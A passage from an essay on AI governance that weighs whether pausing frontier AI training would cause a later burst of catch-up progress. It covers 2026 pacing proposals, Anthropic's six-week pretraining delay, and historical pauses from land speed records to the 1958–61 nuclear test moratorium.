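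Another concern is that researchers who cannot use more compute will work harder to use what they have efficiently. Stein-Perlman doubted this. He did not think developers could easily move people from scaling up models to inventing better methods, and he asked why a company would not already be making as much progress on methods as it could. Some improvements also work only at large scale. But an overhang can build up without extra effort on efficiency, as long as researchers keep finding improvements that a cap prevents them from using in a larger run.

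### The overhang argument in 2026

By late 2026 people who wanted to slow AI down were making this argument themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity limit would mainly restrict pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text before developers refine it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warned in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies would keep improving their methods without using them. If someone then relaxed or broke the limit, a company might quickly return close to the original trend. Rivals might also steal the unused methods.

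They supported the limit anyway. They argued that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained first, and that governments or companies might keep the limit in place or lift it gradually. They would have preferred a version that also restricted work on pretraining methods. Thomas Larsen, who had supported a regulatory pause in 2023, and his co-authors also observed that almost every plan for slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. The same concern influenced *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), which proposed a waiting period before a company uses a new model internally. The proposal would not delay training of the next version, partly because a delay there would leave improved methods unused.

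Outsiders can't easily tell how much computing power AI companies have to spare. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips. It includes a sample account, with figures invented to show the format, in which 7% of compute is idle and 64% goes to research on making AI more capable.

Even chips that are busy serving customers can form part of an overhang. Larsen and Dean wanted companies to shift chips from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and his other co-authors acknowledged that a company could later shift them back, causing a spike in progress. A company that did so would give up revenue from customers. That revenue also weakens the chip-demand objection, because it gives companies a reason to keep buying hardware while they cannot train larger models.

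### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei still called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but considered six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

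The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected the delay to make much less difference. In its model, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, as Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low.

Most of the six weeks may never have been lost, so a loss of two or three days does not prove that a developer can recover about 94% of a 42-day pause. Lifland's estimate is for a delay to pretraining "while not stopping R&D", and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) likewise reports that the delay does not cover all of Anthropic's research. Staff could keep improving methods and existing models. Larsen and his co-authors thought it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into an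 AI able to automate AI research. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic would simply spend the time and compute on post-training.

The forecasters' estimates for other restrictions suggest that the outcome depends heavily on what a company must stop doing. These estimates are rough and refer to different milestones.

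| Restriction | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research (Larsen and Dean) | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About 1 year |

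A two-week wait has a larger estimated effect than a six-week training delay because it applies to every new model and restricts the research itself. But in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that waiting periods have a modest effect in the same group's model, because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

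Some catch-up may still contribute to the figure of two to three days, since a run that starts in January can use methods discovered in November and December. But the figure is a forecast and does not separate time recovered through catch-up from time that Anthropic never lost. Jeffrey Heninger had to look outside AI to learn how fast a technology recovers from a real halt.

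## Whether other technologies caught up after a pause

In December 2023 Heninger searched the history of technology for a halt followed by the kind of jump Belrose feared, and found none. He still thought an overhang was plausible for AI, but not the most likely outcome. He expected AI progress to resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if governments lifted it at all.

### What Heninger looked for

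Heninger's study for AI Impacts looked for technologies that improved steadily, stopped, and then improved much faster until they were back on their old trend. Something outside the technology, such as a law or a war, had to have caused the pause. Some important input also had to keep improving during the pause, as chips would during an AI pause, and then drive the fast growth.

He used two collections of data. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and production volume. AI Impacts' own investigation of discontinuous progress has 21 case studies, most of them series of records. In total, he looked at several hundred graphs. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

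Of the several hundred graphs, only those of technologies that paused can show what happens after a pause. Heninger reports that many of the graphs contain pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but he doesn't say how many of those pauses had an outside cause. The evidence against overhang is therefore limited to a handful of cases.

### Land speed records

The closest match was the land speed record. John Cobb reached about 370 mph in August 1939, days before the Second World War began, and raised the record to 394 mph in 1947. It had barely moved by August 1963, when Craig Breedlove reached 407 mph in a jet-powered car. Over the next 27 months, drivers of jet cars raised it to 601 mph.

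Heninger's explanation is that a car's speed depends mainly on its engine. The war diverted industry from racing, but engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. A rule may have added to the delay. Since 1924, the body that ratified records had required the engine to drive the wheels, which a jet engine does not do. The sport's governing bodies did not agree to count jet cars until December 1964, after drivers had taken them past 530 mph.

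A straight line through the records of 1922 and 1939 rises by about 14 mph a year, which gives a rough measure of how much lost progress the drivers recovered. In August 1963 the record was about 290 mph below that line, or 21 years behind. By November 1965 the gap had shrunk to about 130 mph, so the recovered share c in the formula for lifting a pause would be about 0.56. Between those dates the record rose at roughly six times its old rate. The rapid gains then ended, and when a car first broke the sound barrier in 1997, the record was some 400 mph below the old line, though there was never much reason to expect a straight line to hold for that long.

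Whether this counts as a jump depends on which trend it is compared with. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* reports that the rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 mph a year around the arrival of jets. Measured against one straight line through all the records, no single record was more than ten years ahead of its time. When AI Impacts split the same data into shorter trends, it found four leaps of more than ten years, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. A burst that only returns a technology to its old trend will look modest on a long graph, but it would still shock the people Belrose was worried about, who had got used to the pause.

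The same series contains an earlier stall with a different outcome. The record rose only from 128 mph in 1906 to 134 mph in 1922, a period that includes the First World War. Aircraft engines improved during that war too, and record-breakers used them in the 1920s. But the record then rose at about the same rate as before the stall, as the delay model predicts.

Heninger added that few people cared enough about the land speed record to spend much on it. If it had mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and progress would have been smoother. Greater interest in AI is a poor reason to expect smooth progress after a legal pause, because many companies would want to use better chips immediately but the law would stop them until the pause ended.

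### Pauses that only look like overhang

The graph for optical fibre was the closest to the one Heninger was looking for. The capacity of fibre links rose steadily, stalled, and then rose quickly back to trend. The cause of the stall was technical, rather than a law or war. A new generation of the technology had usually needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it took longer and brought a larger improvement.

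Particle accelerators followed a similar course. Their record collision energy rose in three S-shaped curves, from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. Each curve began with new designs and flattened as physicists reached the limits of those designs.

One reader argued that the cause of a delay should make little difference, since every technology is held back by its last missing part and advances quickly once that part arrives. Heninger replied that this was a different mechanism from catch-up after a ban. He was right to exclude these cases, because fibre engineers spent the stall solving the problem that caused it, and a ban would prevent at least some of that work.

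Aircraft speed is a more misleading case because planes kept getting faster while the official record stood still. The record was 469 mph in April 1939 and 606 mph in November 1945. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts average growth before 1956 at 16 mph a year, which would have brought the record to about 573 mph by November 1945. The official figures therefore look like a six-year halt followed by complete recovery, but a German pilot had secretly reached 624 mph in 1941. If a company secretly kept training larger models during an AI pause, outsiders would likewise see a sudden jump at the end and could mistake it for rapid catch-up.

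### Prohibition and the price of reactors

The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933. Manufacturing improved greatly in those years, and other countries went on brewing and distilling, so American producers could have returned with much lower costs. Heninger could not find out whether they did, because officials changed how they reported the relevant prices. He used estimates of consumption instead, which was lower after Prohibition than before it. This does not suggest a sudden fall in cost, but people might also have drunk less because of taxes, the Depression or changed habits.

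Alcohol is probably a poor test of whether a technology catches up after a pause, because its cost falls slowly. Heninger notes that the price of alcohol for drinking at home rose by 44% between 2000 and 2023, while prices in general rose by 79%, so alcohol became about 1% cheaper each year relative to other goods. If costs fell at that rate in the 1920s, a full catch-up after thirteen years of Prohibition would have lowered them by about 12%, which would be easy to miss even in good data.

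Heninger also compared hopes for nuclear deregulation with what the overhang model would predict. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, before their costs rose. Advocates of deregulation say that looser rules could bring costs back down to their earlier level, about a tenth of today's. Heninger calculated that continuing the 1960s trend to the present would make reactors about a million times cheaper. No advocate expects that, so he concluded that even optimists about nuclear power do not believe in overhang.

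Heninger's factor of a million comes from a line he fitted to reactor costs from 1963 to 1966. On that line, costs fall a hundredfold between 2000 and 2023, or about 18% a year. At that rate, they would have fallen by a factor of roughly 100,000 from 1966 to 2023. Actual costs have risen tenfold since the 1960s, so the projected cost is about a million times lower than the actual one. Four years of data cannot support a forecast of nearly sixty years, and a reactor can't cost less than its steel and concrete. Heninger conceded that the extrapolation was probably unreasonable.

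Without a credible trend, nobody can say how far costs would have to fall from today's level to catch up fully. Someone who believes in overhang could count a tenfold fall as an example. The comparison also relies on what advocates expect, since governments have not yet removed the restrictions. One reader thought nuclear power was a case of overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that companies have mostly not built. He expected growth after deregulation to be slow at first, while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, and then faster, though without full recovery.

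### Why there might be so few examples

Part of Heninger's explanation was the regulatory ratchet. But if governments seldom lift bans completely, the lack of examples is weak evidence of what would happen if one did lift a ban. Bans may also end more often than he suggests. He cites a 2023 study by Zach Freitas-Groff of policies that voters narrowly decided in state referendums, only about 40% of which were still in force a few decades later.

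Heninger also suggested that a ban drives away investors and talent. New technologies often make no profit and depend on people who believe in their future. Even a temporary ban would damage that belief, since investors would reasonably fear an extension. Venture capital could leave quickly and perhaps return quickly, but students would choose other fields and experienced workers would change careers, and winning them back would take longer. Progress after the ban might then be slower than before.

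This fits AI less well now than it did in 2023. Developers who paused training larger models would keep most of their present income for a while and would still have a reason to keep their engineers. One commenter thought a pause might even attract investment if other research continued, because new companies could catch up while the leaders were unable to train anything bigger. Investors would presumably react differently to an indefinite ban, since much of AI's value to them lies in models nobody has built yet. Loss of talent is therefore a good reason to doubt a jump after a decade-long ban on most AI research, but a weak reason to doubt one after a pause of a year or two on the largest training runs.

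A reader on the AI Impacts blog questioned whether the other technologies were comparable to AI. He argued that the bottleneck for most of them is research into the technology itself, whereas the bottleneck for AI might be compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. Land speed gives this objection some support, because it depended most obviously on one input from another industry, and Heninger found a burst of progress there after a pause. However, racing cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so a halt in racing did not slow engine development. AI developers buy a large share of advanced chips, so a pause in AI could slow chip development.

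Heninger also set a stricter test than the overhang argument requires. A commenter pointed out that overhang doesn't require catching up, because AI could stay permanently behind where it would have been without a pause and still progress unusually fast in the first years afterwards. The land speed record from 1963 to 1965 fits that definition, so Heninger should have answered that one technology partly showed an overhang, rather than none.

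### Navies between the wars

Readers also proposed a military example. After the First World War, the leading naval powers agreed at the Washington Naval Conference to limit their battleships. The treaty system collapsed in 1936, and the United States built warships very quickly during the Second World War. The reader who made the case counted a smaller escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one. By that measure, the American carrier fleet grew from 7.3 to 61.2, more than eightfold. Aircraft had also improved greatly while the treaties were in force, as chips would during an AI pause.

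Heninger looked up the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. He found something like overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval history blogger then convinced him that the data were unreliable. They mixed warships with supply vessels and ships in service with ships in reserve, and some figures seemed wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger also doubted that better data would help, because the size of a navy mostly reflects how threatened a country feels and how much it decides to spend.

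The blogger argued that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, and that without a war it would not have had more than thirty large carriers in 1945. The timing supports him, since the naval treaties ended in 1936 but most of the new carriers came after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

A better candidate, which Heninger did not discuss, is the halt in nuclear testing that began in late 1958. President Eisenhower suspended American tests for a year from 31 October to allow negotiations on a test ban. The Soviet government agreed to negotiate but not to stop testing, though it did stop after 3 November. Neither country tested again until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a series of 45 explosions in 65 days. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives the number of tests in each year.

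| Country | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 | 0 |
| United States | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 | 47 |
| Britain and France | 7 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| All four | 55 | 116 | 0 | 3 | 71 | 178 | 50 |

Barnett counted the 1958–61 nuclear testing moratorium among those that lasted, because a treaty followed in 1963. But countries conducted 249 nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962, before the treaty, and 1962 was the busiest year of testing in history.

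By the end of 1962, the Soviet Union had more than made up for the nuclear tests it missed during the halt, but the United States had not. At their average rates for 1957 and 1958, the Soviet Union would have carried out 100 tests from 1959 to 1962 and the United States 218. They actually carried out 138 and 106. Both governments may have hurried to finish tests before the halt, but using the 1957 rate alone gives expected totals of 64 and 128, which lead to the same conclusion.

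Preparation explains much of this difference. In the foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), an official American history, John Foster writes that the Soviet series showed every sign of careful planning. The United States had dismantled most of its testing infrastructure and found the return painful and very expensive. Time's *The Atom*, written soon after the Soviet series began, reported that most experts thought the Soviet Union had prepared for at least a year. Scientists who wanted testing to continue later cited the moratorium when they warned that weapons expertise could decay in as little as three to five years without tests.

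Politics determined when the surge came and how large it was. The Soviet government chose when to resume testing, and President Kennedy resumed American testing in response. The number of tests is also only loosely related to how much the weapons improved.

Still, according to Time, American laboratories had developed some 30 weapons since 1958 that they had not been able to test fully. These designs were more like the unused training methods that worried Larsen and his co-authors in 2026 than like cheaper chips. The moratorium is therefore an example of rapid activity after restrictions suddenly ended, but weak evidence that improving hardware alone would cause it. The country that had used the pause to prepare for its end gained the most.
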